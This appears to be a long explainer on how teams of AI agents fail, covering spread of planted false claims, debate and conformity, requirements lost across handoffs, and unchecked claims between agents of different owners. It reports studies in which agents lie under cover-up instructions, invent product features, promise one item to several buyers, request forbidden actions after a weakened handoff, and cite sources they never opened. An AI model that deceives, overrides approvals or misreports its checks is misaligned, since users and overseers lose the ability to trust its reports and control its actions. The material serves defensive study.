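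sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The infection rate β is the chance that an agent with the false claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The part before the plus sign covers agents that had the claim and kept it. The part after it covers agents that didn't have the claim but caught it from at least one of the agents j whose messages they read. The chance of catching it is 1 minus the product of the chances that each agent j doesn't pass it on.

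For example, if β is 0.37, an agent that reads one infected colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. An agent that reads four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%. The chance is just as high even if all four colleagues copied the claim from the same source.

Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology.

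| Topology | Infection rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Decentralised mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Each message in the mesh was less likely to pass on the claim, but every agent read four others, so the claim still reached almost all of them.

These rates describe how a meaningless code word spread, not how easily agents believe something false. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its output contained the word. Agents had no particular reason to remove it, which may explain why recovery was close to zero. The fits are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose two rates to match only four points on each curve.

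They also fitted the model to records of attacks that used real false claims. The infection rates were 0.36 and 0.27 in two mesh systems, and 0.47 and 0.22 in two hub systems. The attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time in one hub system and 42% in the other, so topology alone is a poor predictor of a team's risk. The model's predictions were less accurate here, typically differing from the observed share of infected agents by about 17 percentage points.

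The same model predicts that a small error will start to spread if βρ(A) > δ, where A is the table of who reads whom and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly messages circulate. For five agents, ρ(A) is 2 with a hub and 4 in a full mesh, so βρ(A) is 1.34 for the hub and 1.48 for the mesh, far above either recovery rate δ. In a one-way chain, nothing circulates, so ρ(A) is 0 and the model predicts no spread. Yet the code word reached 92% of the agents in the chain, which shows that an error can do damage in a single pass through a pipeline.

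How far an error spreads can depend heavily on where it starts. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In the two hub systems, the notice reached every agent when it started in the hub, but only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other when it started in a worker. A hub can therefore contain a worker's mistake as well as spread its own. When the notice started in the first or central agent, it reached every agent in five of six systems and 89% in the sixth, even though some teams included reviewers. This was a severe test because agents are supposed to follow their instructions.

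When a false claim arrived in an ordinary message, its effect also depended on its wording. A bare false claim rarely affected the final result, but in five of the six systems, false claims that looked like company policy or an urgent security fix corrupted 77% to 100% of results.

To keep errors from spreading, Xie and colleagues tested a program that reads every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. The setting that uses the least computation forwards uncertain claims with a warning, while the strictest checks them against a knowledge base.

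In tests on three systems, the final result stayed free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the lowest-token setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. Each usable result without the false claim took about 21,000 tokens with the lowest-token setting, 58,000 with the strictest, and 13,000 with self-review. When the researchers kept the checks but turned off blocking, only 3% of results stayed free of it, about the same as with no protection.

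The strictest setting relies on a knowledge base that the researchers built for their tasks, but a release team seldom has one for code it has just written. A program that can block any message is also a central checkpoint, so a team of equals that installs one is no longer fully decentralised.

### What debate adds to a vote

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) traces the method to work by Du and colleagues in 2023. Debate is supposed to help agents correct mistakes by exposing them to good arguments, but some of its benefit could come from having several answers to vote on.

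*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tasks, including common-sense questions for Qwen. But on arithmetic, a vote among the Qwen agents scored 99%, and five rounds of open debate lowered the score to 67%.

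Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat each other's answers as evidence. Suppose an agent's belief has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads an answer from a similar agent, which is also right 60% of the time, and adds 1 to the weight of that answer. Its chance of being right rises to 4/6 if the other agent was right and falls to 3/6 if the other agent was wrong. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which is still 60%. A process whose expected value stays the same in this way is called a martingale.

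Debate can make the final vote less accurate because it makes the agents' answers more alike. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority will be right 68% of the time. If debate makes all five agree without improving their average accuracy, the group will be right only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments behind them, which rules out the main way debate is supposed to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents use the discussion to infer an underlying concept. Under certain conditions, such a debate can beat a vote. The two theories are compatible, since debate should help agents that can recognise a sound argument they wouldn't have found themselves but do little for agents that only count answers.

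Some newer methods combine debate and voting. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes one that shows every agent the majority answer from the previous round, partly to encourage agents to check it. Given Hussain and Nielbo's results, seeing the majority answer could also encourage agents to copy it.

### Keeping judgements independent

The simplest protection is for agents to answer before they hear from others, but the team has to keep those first answers. Hussain and Nielbo's models all answered alone first, and many still changed their answers. Voting scored higher in Choi and colleagues' experiment because it counted the original answers. For the shop, a program could collect the tester's and the security reviewer's verdicts before showing either agent the other's.

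An agent should still be able to change its verdict when it learns something new, but asking it for a good reason isn't enough. Hussain and Nielbo wrote a prompt that told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. Like the others, this prompt also prevented corrections. On broad-knowledge questions, it preserved 4.9 points of right answers but lost 10.7 points of corrections. A better rule for the shop would require evidence that someone can check, such as the result of trying to download another customer's invoice.

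The team can also hide which agent gave each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li removed the labels that showed an agent which answer was its own and which came from a peer. They took how often an agent that disagreed with a peer switched to the peer's answer and subtracted how often it kept its own. For Qwen-32B on broad-knowledge questions, removing the labels reduced this difference from 0.608, a strong preference for the peer's answer, to 0.024, almost no preference.

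Equal treatment doesn't ensure that an agent picks the right answer. It makes sense among copies of one model, but in a mixed team a name may indicate expertise. Hiding names would probably help most when agents first compare verdicts. The shop can still keep the names in its log so that people can trace an error to its source.

Recording dissent has less direct support. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, having one peer give the right answer when the majority was wrong reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on broad-knowledge questions, and from 71.0% to 54.9% on short factual ones. Soffer and colleagues found almost no benefit from a correct peer in the same group as the wrong majority. Neither study tested keeping a permanent record of objections.

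Appointing an agent to disagree made little difference in Hussain and Nielbo's tests when that agent offered a second wrong answer, which suggests that a dissenter helps mainly by supplying the right answer. The shop should therefore keep the content of an objection, even if the reviewer later withdraws it. For example, if the reviewer warned that customers could download each other's invoices, the release agent needs to see that warning and the result of the test that checked it.

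## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

Agents that reach their verdicts independently still depend on what the others pass to them, so a team can fail at a handoff even if every agent does its own part well.

### Sound parts that fail together

Suppose the online shop keeps its invoices in a storage folder, and a setting on the live servers controls whether that folder is private. The security reviewer reads the changed code, which contains only the folder's name, and assumes that the tester, who runs the whole program, has checked the setting. The tester uses a different folder on its test computer and assumes that privacy is the security reviewer's job. Both approve the change. If the live folder is public, anyone with a link to an invoice can read it without logging in.

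Neither agent made a mistake in the work the shop gave it. The shop asked the tester to test the program's behaviour and the reviewer to read the code, but it asked nobody to check that the code and the setting fitted together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

The number of possible interactions between agents' parts grows like the number of channels between peers. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or six for four agents and 45 for ten. Suppose that each agent's part has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and that each pair of sound parts has a 1% chance of failing when combined. With four agents, the chance of at least one faulty part is about 4% and the chance of at least one failing pair is about 6%. With ten agents, the figures are about 10% and 36%. Checking every part perfectly would remove the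 10% risk but leave the 36% risk.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Many pairs of parts never affect each other, and some failures occur only when three parts interact. The 1% is also invented, and the real rate varies greatly depending on the work.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, measured how often two agents' changes to a program work separately but fail when combined. They ran the same tests on each change alone and on the combination, and counted only the failures that combining them introduced. Such failures occurred in one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of changes from the history of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. They occurred in 97% of runs on tasks the researchers built around 12 Django functions so that the changes would interfere.

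The low figure probably understates the risk for a team of agents. People had already reviewed the changes in Django's history, and Xia and colleagues note that such changes may contain few unresolved conflicts. The high figure doesn't measure how often conflicts occur, because the researchers created them on purpose, but it shows that agents rarely avoid a conflict they don't know about. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical conflict, in which one agent renames a data field while another writes code that uses the old name. Each agent's copy of the program works, but the merged program breaks.

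### Repairing the joins

A more precise plan prevents some of these failures. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same program from a shared description. Both used a list when the description specified adding each job to a particular list. But where it only required publishing positions, the agents stored them in different ways and the parts didn't fit. Dividing the work still lowered performance by 15.7 percentage points even when both agents had identical starting code and instructions to preserve it.

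Agents also need to act on what they tell each other. Pairs of agents in *CooperBench* (2026) announced their plans but still produced work that failed when merged, sometimes because an agent didn't do what it had promised.

Showing an agent a change that already exists seems to work better. When Xia and colleagues sent an agent a message describing the other agent's completed change, 82% of the runs recovered. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs of agents whose tasks contradicted each other. When the agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, three ways of merging their work succeeded in 10% to 16% of cases. With open models, the best parallel arrangement succeeded in 28% of cases, while letting one agent finish and hand its work to the other succeeded in 60%. So a handoff can lose information,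 but it can also let the second agent notice a conflict and fix it.

Testing combinations, as Xia and colleagues did, finds failures that separate tests miss. For the shop, this means running the new code with the live servers' settings and trying to open an invoice without logging in. A large team can't test every pair, since 20 changes make 190 pairs, but it can test all the changes together and examine pairs only if that test fails. Carlini's compiler project had to do something similar with files that failed only in pairs. The team must still resolve any conflict it finds. In *The Specification Gap*, a program that detected conflicts helped explain why the parts didn't fit, but it didn't help a merging agent repair them, whereas a better description did.

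The shop could also require both the tester and the security reviewer to check the storage setting. This would help if they check it separately, but each might skim because the other is also responsible. Or it could make one agent responsible for each important join. The tester might take the join between the code and the live settings, and the release agent would then wait for the tester's report on it. This doesn't require an orchestrator, because different agents can be responsible for different joins. Both ideas are sensible, but none of these studies measured either one.

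### A requirement that has to survive ten handoffs

Suppose a customer's request says that only the main account holder may download invoices, and this requirement passes through a series of summaries before it reaches the agent that acts on it. If it survives each handoff with probability p, independently of the others, it survives k handoffs with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.95, it survives three handoffs about 86% of the time and ten handoffs only about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of surviving all ten, it would need to survive each one about 99.5% of the time.

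The formula assumes that no later agent restores a requirement once it has been dropped, but later agents sometimes can, as Liu (2026) found in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one experiment, eight agents in turn each attempted the same world once, from different starting situations. After each attempt, the agent wrote a note of up to 300 characters for its successor, which saw nothing else from earlier attempts. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that made all eight attempts and remembered everything. The notes were long enough in principle, because an agent given the rules in 300 characters almost always succeeded.

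All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth attempt, the chain performed as well as a single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 attempts, depending on the model. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six, lost 19% of what it would have gained from its full history.

For GPT-6.1-sol, a rule stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. Each agent also explored the world for itself, and a rule missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. If s is the share of rules stated correctly, losses and gains balance when 0.11s = 0.14(1 − s), which gives s = 0.56, close to the 50% at which Liu's notes levelled off.

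The shop's agents can rediscover some things in the same way. An agent can click a download button and learn that it is broken, but it can't learn from the program that the customer wanted to restrict downloads to the main account holder. If that requirement disappears from the summaries, later agents can't recover it from their work, so the simple formula fits this requirement better than it fits Liu's rules.

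### Writing each summary from the full record

To find where the loss came from, Liu then changed what the agents could read. The table gives GPT-6.1-sol's average scores over the last four attempts in the ten worlds where the chain had lowered its scores the most.

| What each attempt starts from | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
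| A 300-character note based on the full record of all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The memory of one agent that made every attempt | 4.24 |

New agents given the full record did as well as the agent that remembered everything, so changing agents did no harm. Cutting the record to 300 characters a single time did some harm, but most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. Observations that no single agent could yet explain never reached an agent that might have put them together.

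With access to the full record, GPT-6.1-sol recovered 70% of the loss in these ten worlds, and GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% in the corresponding worlds. Liu picked worlds with especially large losses, which may exaggerate the benefit because some of those losses were probably due to bad luck. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1-sol recovered about 61%.

Fixed formats didn't help here. When Liu asked GPT-6.1-sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, the model scored 1.57, slightly below its 1.65 with the ordinary request. A format can prompt an agent to pass on what it knows, but the agent still can't pass on a conclusion it hasn't reached. A longer note did help, raising the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters.

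Models tend to make more mistakes when they have more to read, so giving every agent the full record creates its own problem. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) defines handoff loss as the extra failures when a step starts from a summary instead of the full record, after adjusting for the failures the longer record would have caused. Liu's recommendation avoids much of this problem. The team stores the full record and shows it to whichever agent writes the next summary, while the agent that does the work reads only the summary. For the shop, that means writing each summary with the customer's original request at hand.

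### When a requirement becomes a remark

A requirement can lose its force even when every handoff mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is still present from information that still governs what the next agent does. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a supplier, but its rules require a security review first. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff to the next agent also mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality to complete later that shouldn't cause a missed deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

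Sun and colleagues fixed the permissions for each task in advance, including what was forbidden, who could approve it and what an agent could safely do in the meantime. A reviewing agent saw all of this and identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff in one of several ways, and an executing agent chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full rules. Nobody granted approval along the way, so any change in the requirement's force came from the handoff. The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes and kept only cases in which the reviewer had been right.

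| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
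| Summarised it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most requirements, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because it gave that agent both the decision and an excuse to go ahead. The shop had a similar problem when each agent assumed that another would deal with the storage setting.

The rates also varied greatly between models.

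| Model | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 22.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 27.8% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 70.4% | 43.1% |

These figures understate the problem because about a quarter of the episodes were controls that passed the requirement on directly. None of those failed, so the highest possible rate was about 74%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to it. Reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent failures. It made DeepSeek V4 Pro request more forbidden actions, and in a smaller set of tests it raised GPT-5.4's rate from 0% to 17.6%.

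These rates don't estimate how often real teams lose a requirement, because the researchers invented the tasks and chose kinds of handoff that they expected to cause trouble. They also told the executing agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which makes a weakened requirement more dangerous than it would be for an agent that asks questions. The zero rates in the controls are still informative, because the same models respected the requirement when it reached them intact.

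### Explicit stop conditions

Sun and colleagues also tested a repair on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. They ran each one twice, and the executing agent requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. They then added four statements saying that the action must stop, what had to happen first, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. The forbidden requests fell to zero, and the share of runs in which the agent recognised the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

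The instruction to stop was particularly effective. In a related test with newly written handoffs, agents requested the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs without a repair and in none when the handoff included an explicit statement that the action was blocked. Naming the missing approval without saying that it blocked the action lowered the rate only to 73.4%. Naming only who was responsible for the approval lowered it to 21.9%, which gives some support to naming an owner for every open requirement. The shop's reviewer should therefore write "do not install until the ownership test passes" rather than just "the ownership test is outstanding". However, these repairs relied on the correct permissions, so a real team can add them only if an agent still has access to the original requirement.

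The team can also leave the handoff alone and make the executing agent check its permissions before acting. That reduced forbidden requests from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. If the release agent's check blocks the invoice feature, customers are safe for the moment. But the security approval is still recorded in the log as a formality, and an agent that reads the log next month may rely on that description, so the shop needs to repair the record as well as run the check.

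Restrictions on the use of information are also easier to lose than the information itself. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined handoffs that contained both useful facts and limits on who could see private details. The survival of those limits was scored from 0 (all missing) to 1 (all intact). The average was about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, although nearly all the useful facts survived. Clear wording again helped greatly. When the limit was as vague as "use discretion", the next agent revealed the private detail in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases, depending on the model, while an explicit restriction kept this below 15% for all three.

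A fixed format worked even better when its contents were right. Given a correct list of who could see each item, the two main models leaked nothing in 48 tests each, but with a deliberately wrong list there were 44 leaks in 48 tests. The researchers took the correct list from their own answers, so the tests don't show whether an agent can write one.

A single agent that could see all the private details and the restrictions on sharing them leaked more often than agents that worked from a handoff, so handoffs weren't the only cause of leaks. A summary can protect private details by leaving them out, but if it includes one, it also needs to include the restriction on sharing it.

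### When silence looks like a result

Some agents hand over nothing. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied a system that diagnoses computer faults from detailed records of a Linux machine's activity. It divides each investigation among several workers, and another component writes the final diagnosis from their reports. In a campaign with 554 workers, reporting was voluntary, and 98 workers (nearly 18%) passed on nothing. The system treated this as "nothing found", but 51% of the workers in the campaign had stopped exactly at their step limit, which suggests that many hadn't finished.

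A silent worker may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, run out of steps, or found the cause and failed to report it. The count of 98 doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it measures how often information failed to arrive but doesn't measure how many diagnoses were wrong as a result.

The researchers found another loss in separate field data from 720 runs. The software around the agent cut off tool results at a fixed length, which shortened 34% of them and always removed whatever came last. One list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results arrived in only 4.7%. The system was much worse at diagnosing faults whose evidence was in the second list. This is only a correlation, and the two kinds of fault may have differed in difficulty anyway.

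Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the cuts caused wrong answers in a controlled experiment of 145 runs. They repaired the system, then put the defects back one at a time while keeping the model, tools and tasks the same. For faults in programs that started during the recording, the repaired system was right in 14 of 15 runs and the system with the cuts in 15 of 15. The cuts instead raised the typical number of tool calls from 53 to 68, because the agent had to find the evidence another way.

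An agent with no other way to find the missing information may do worse. The experiment included a large recording from a working system, with a fault that left few other traces. The repaired version was right in three of six runs, and the version with the cuts was right in none of five. Those samples are too small to settle the question, and the experiment covered one system running on one model.

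The repaired system also made workers report automatically, but the published results mainly concern the cuts, so nobody has measured how much automatic reporting helped by itself. It takes little enough work to adopt anyway. The shop could require each agent to answer "problem found", "checked, no problem found" or "not finished", and the program that blocks installation could treat a missing answer as "not finished".

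### How common these failures are

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a scheme they call MAST. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from poor coordination between agents and 24% from poor checking of the result.

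Handoff problems are spread across these groups. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of the failures, lost earlier parts of the conversation in 2.8% and withheld information in 0.85%, together about a tenth of the total. Another 12.4% came from agents that didn't know when their task was finished.

The low figure for withheld information may be misleading. A person or model reading the record can spot a missing fact only if the record shows that some agent had it. A reviewer that never looks at a storage setting, for example, leaves no record of what the setting was. The figure also comes from agents that worked for one principal, and agents with different owners may have reasons to withhold information from each other. Most of the systems had an orchestrator or some other hierarchy, and they ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the proportions may differ for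 teams without a hierarchy in late 2026.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that developers and users reported. From 22,848 closed reports in 21 projects, the researchers selected 944 about several agents working together. The largest group, at 22%, concerned how the system ran and coordinated its agents. The most frequent problem in that group was coordination and handoffs, with 62 reports. Of the 540 causes the researchers could identify, 29.4% were faults in the workflow, 11.7% were faults in connecting tools and 11.1% were faults in memory.

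Many of these causes were ordinary programming errors. In one project, the receiving agent got no task because the software added the user's message to the conversation only after the handoff, which a better prompt can't fix. The reports also overrepresent obvious failures, such as crashes and endless loops. If a team of agents drops a requirement without saying so but still delivers a working program, the failure may go unreported.

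Rehman and colleagues found fixes for only 37.9% of the problems with running and coordinating agents. One proposal was to end a conversation by calling a function, so that the system no longer depended on a model writing the right word. This seems sensible, but the study records only which fixes developers proposed or adopted, not how well they worked.

Cemri and colleagues measured the effect of two repairs to ChatDev, a system in which agents take on the roles of people in a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a new topology raised it to 40.6%, but the repaired system still failed more than half the time.

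## Why agents of different owners do not check each other's claims

The online shop owns all four agents in its release team, so it can open their logs, rewrite their instructions and settle their disputes. That changes if the shop moves its invoices to a hosting company whose own agent controls the storage settings. When the shop's tester asks whether the invoice folder is private, the hosting agent says it is, and the tester can't look at the setting to check. If the folder has been public for a month, the hosting company may not want to admit it.

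The two agents now serve different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, calls a system multi-principal if at least two independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the others' agents. If the agents disagree, neither principal can decide alone who is right. They have to reach an agreement, follow a policy they accepted in advance, or go to an arbiter they both recognise. Each agent also holds documents, passwords and instructions that the other can't see, so neither side sees the whole exchange.

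The other agent's claims may be false even if nobody told it to lie. *Toolflation* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which sales agents told to beat a rival claimed features their product lacked, even when they were also told to be honest.

### An experiment with separate owners

In October 2026, a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce published *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such exchanges fail. The team analysed more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent was a recent model from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, working through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment with private files, tools and passwords. Agents could look each other up in a directory, send messages and wait for replies.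 In each run, one lead agent submitted the final result.

| Kind of work | Interests | What agents keep private | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Shared | Documents | 224 |
| Customer records | Shared | Records | 48 |
| Risk management | Shared | Web access or a password | 19 |
| Data requests in a growing team | Shared | Background information | 83 |
| Software engineering | Partly shared | Parts of the data, rules, policies | 46 |
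| Security incidents | Partly shared | Evidence, or a memo ordering a cover-up | 10 |
| Commerce | Opposed | Prices, stock, policies | 32 |
| Contract negotiation | Opposed | Prices, performance figures | 26 |

For each run, the researchers recorded what happened in the environment, such as which tools an agent used and which files it changed. They also checked whether the final result was correct and judged each agent's conduct, including whether it lied, revealed secrets or acted against its own principal. The environment records are important because a message such as "I have no access" doesn't by itself show whether it is true, mistaken or a lie.

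### Four groups of failures

Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted the failures into 20 kinds in four groups. One group, discovery and delegation, covers agents that don't find out what others can do, or don't ask them to do it. In one legal task, the lead agent needed a loan commitment letter that another agent held. It contacted none of the three specialists in its directory and wrote that the letter wasn't available for review, but its work still scored 0.74 out of 1.

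Whether a lead contacted anyone depended mainly on the wording of the task. Leads tended to write to the specialists when the task named the documents those agents held, but often wrote to nobody when it didn't, although the directory was still available. In 46 runs, leads that used OpenAI's Codex harness sent no messages and never mentioned the agents in the directory.

Failures of grounding and consistency occur when an agent acts on a mistaken belief about what information another agent has, or when two agents file contradictory records. In a simulated security incident, the commander agent recorded the cause as a fault in a content-delivery service, while the forensic agent recorded it as the misuse of an access token. The commander had withheld the log entry that would have settled the question. Both records passed validation because nothing in the system compared them.

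Verification failures include trusting a claim without checking it and noticing a contradiction without acting on it. In one marketplace dispute, an escrow agent was holding $428 while it decided whether a parcel had reached the buyer. The rules allowed a refund if the seller had sent the parcel to a postcode other than the one on the order. The seller's agent said the postcodes matched, and the escrow agent believed it, although the seller's own record showed a different postcode. The escrow agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers and refused to pay the seller, but it kept holding the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

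The last group, conduct and fidelity, covers agents that act against their principal's legitimate interests or the rules of the exchange. In one software release, a security agent had to check whether a program contained a known malicious package. It asked the release agent to search the lockfile, which lists every package version the program installs. The release agent had private instructions to cover up the problem, and it refused to give more details and mentioned only an unrelated security update. The security agent filed "BLOCK", and the release agent filed "ship" anyway.

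That run scored 0.88 out of 1, because most of the scoring checks concerned other parts of the two agents' records. The security agent had behaved well, since it asked for evidence and withheld its approval when it got none, but it had no power to stop the release. The shop's rule that nothing goes live without both approvals would have helped only if a program enforced it, and two separate companies would first have to agree to let a program do that.

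A perfect score can also hide a failure. In a dispute over poor service, a client and a vendor both recorded a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks, but before they settled, the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about what caused one of the faults.

### Whether any agent went back to the source

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a document or any other source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, the agents had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final. The lead agent submitted the correct answer and said that four news outlets agreed, but it had opened none of the pages and was relying on what other agents had quoted. In another run, only one agent could reach the web. Its usual browsing tool was blocked, so it told the others that it had no access, without trying an ordinary command-line request.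 The team believed it and failed the task.

The transcripts don't quite support the paper's stronger version of the finding, that no agent verifies a peer's factual claim on its own initiative. Agents repeated calculations, compared claims with their own files and asked for evidence. In many scenarios they couldn't check the source because it was in another agent's container. In the World Cup run, however, the lead could at least have asked a second agent to open the same pages.

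It is also unclear what some agents should have done after noticing a contradiction. A shopping agent that needed eight tents saw that the merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a public dispatch list. It asked for the stock figures, but the merchant's agent refused to give them or to promise delivery. The shopper gave up, although the merchant had 40 tents. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as detecting a problem without acting on it, but the shopper couldn't have forced the merchant to sell.

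The study shows which failures occur but doesn't measure how common they are. Analysis agents did much of the tagging and people checked the consequential tags, so a rare case of an agent rechecking a source could have gone unnoticed. The study also confounded models with harnesses. The Claude models, for example, always ran in Claude Code. Some agents lied because the researchers had given them a cover story, so the share of runs with a lie would be a poor guide to how often agents lie in ordinary business.

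### Why the least reliable member is only an upper bound

When a result depends on several participants, a system without built-in checks can be less reliable than its least reliable participant. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system inherits that participant's reliability, which is too optimistic in this case. Suppose the shop releases an invoice only if a payment company's agent confirms the sale, an identity company's agent confirms who the customer is, and the hosting agent confirms that the folder is private. The first two are right 99% of the time and the hosting agent 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three claims are right in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78% of cases.

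The weakest member's 80% is therefore an upper bound. The system reaches it only if the other two agents are never wrong when the hosting agent is right. If the errors never coincide, the system is right 78% of the time, so in this example the bound is close whatever the correlation. The bound is much less informative when there are many claims. If a result needs 20 independent claims that are each right 99% of the time, all of them will be right only about 82% of the time, even though the system has no weak member.

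A system can be more reliable than its weakest member if it doesn't need every claim, for instance when two sources report the same fact. Checking also helps, especially where claims are least reliable. Making the payment and identity agents perfect would raise the system's overall reliability only from 78% to 80%. Catching and correcting nine in ten of the hosting agent's false claims would raise it to 96%.

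### A check that never looks at the goods

Agents do check claims when a platform offers a check as an obvious step, but the check has to draw on something other than the seller's word. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated online markets in which 100 agents bought and sold used goods for separate users. They saved three markets after 30 simulated days, then had one of five models run 20 of the agents in each for another week. As on many real sites, accepting an offer didn't reserve the item.

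All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, although their instructions told them to trade honestly. They made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when they also had sales targets and deadlines. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of their agreed sales completed with a missing or misdescribed item rose from 15% to 33%.

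That 33% comes to 370 sales, and in 356 of them the buyer had used the platform's inspection step before confirming. The step only returned the quality value stored with the listing, so the buyer could not check the goods independently. The usual measure of success, the share of agreed deals recorded as completed, fell only from 86% under ordinary instructions to 83% under exploitative ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that the figures would have been 70% and 56% if inspections had revealed the true quality and buyers had then refused.

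### Checks built into the exchange

Based on their transcripts, Shekkizhar and colleagues propose that the protocol require checks rather than leave them to an agent's initiative. In one scenario, a training agent handed a saved copy of an AI model to a release agent, and the rules required an automatic comparison before release. The first round failed with a difference of 13.77. Each resubmission was compared at new positions, which made it harder to pass by repairing only the parts already tested. The release went ahead after two rounds found no difference.

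The same approach could have helped the buyer in the escrow dispute. If the seller had to file its record before the decision, a program could have compared the postcode in it with the one on the order and issued the refund. But comparing two parties' records detects only disagreements between them. In another incident, a security analyst found that the lead had isolated the wrong computer, but the lead refused to change it when the analyst objected. The analyst described the right computer in its report but still entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine, so a program comparing that field with the lead's would have found a match.

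Some rules make lying unprofitable without anyone having to detect it. In the study's sealed-bid auctions, the item went to the highest bid that a buyer had authority to make. Agents that tried to deceive the others lost to honest agents that bid more, because a false story doesn't change which bid is highest. This works where a number decides the outcome and someone can confirm each bidder's authority, but the shop couldn't use such a rule to find out whether its invoice folder is private.

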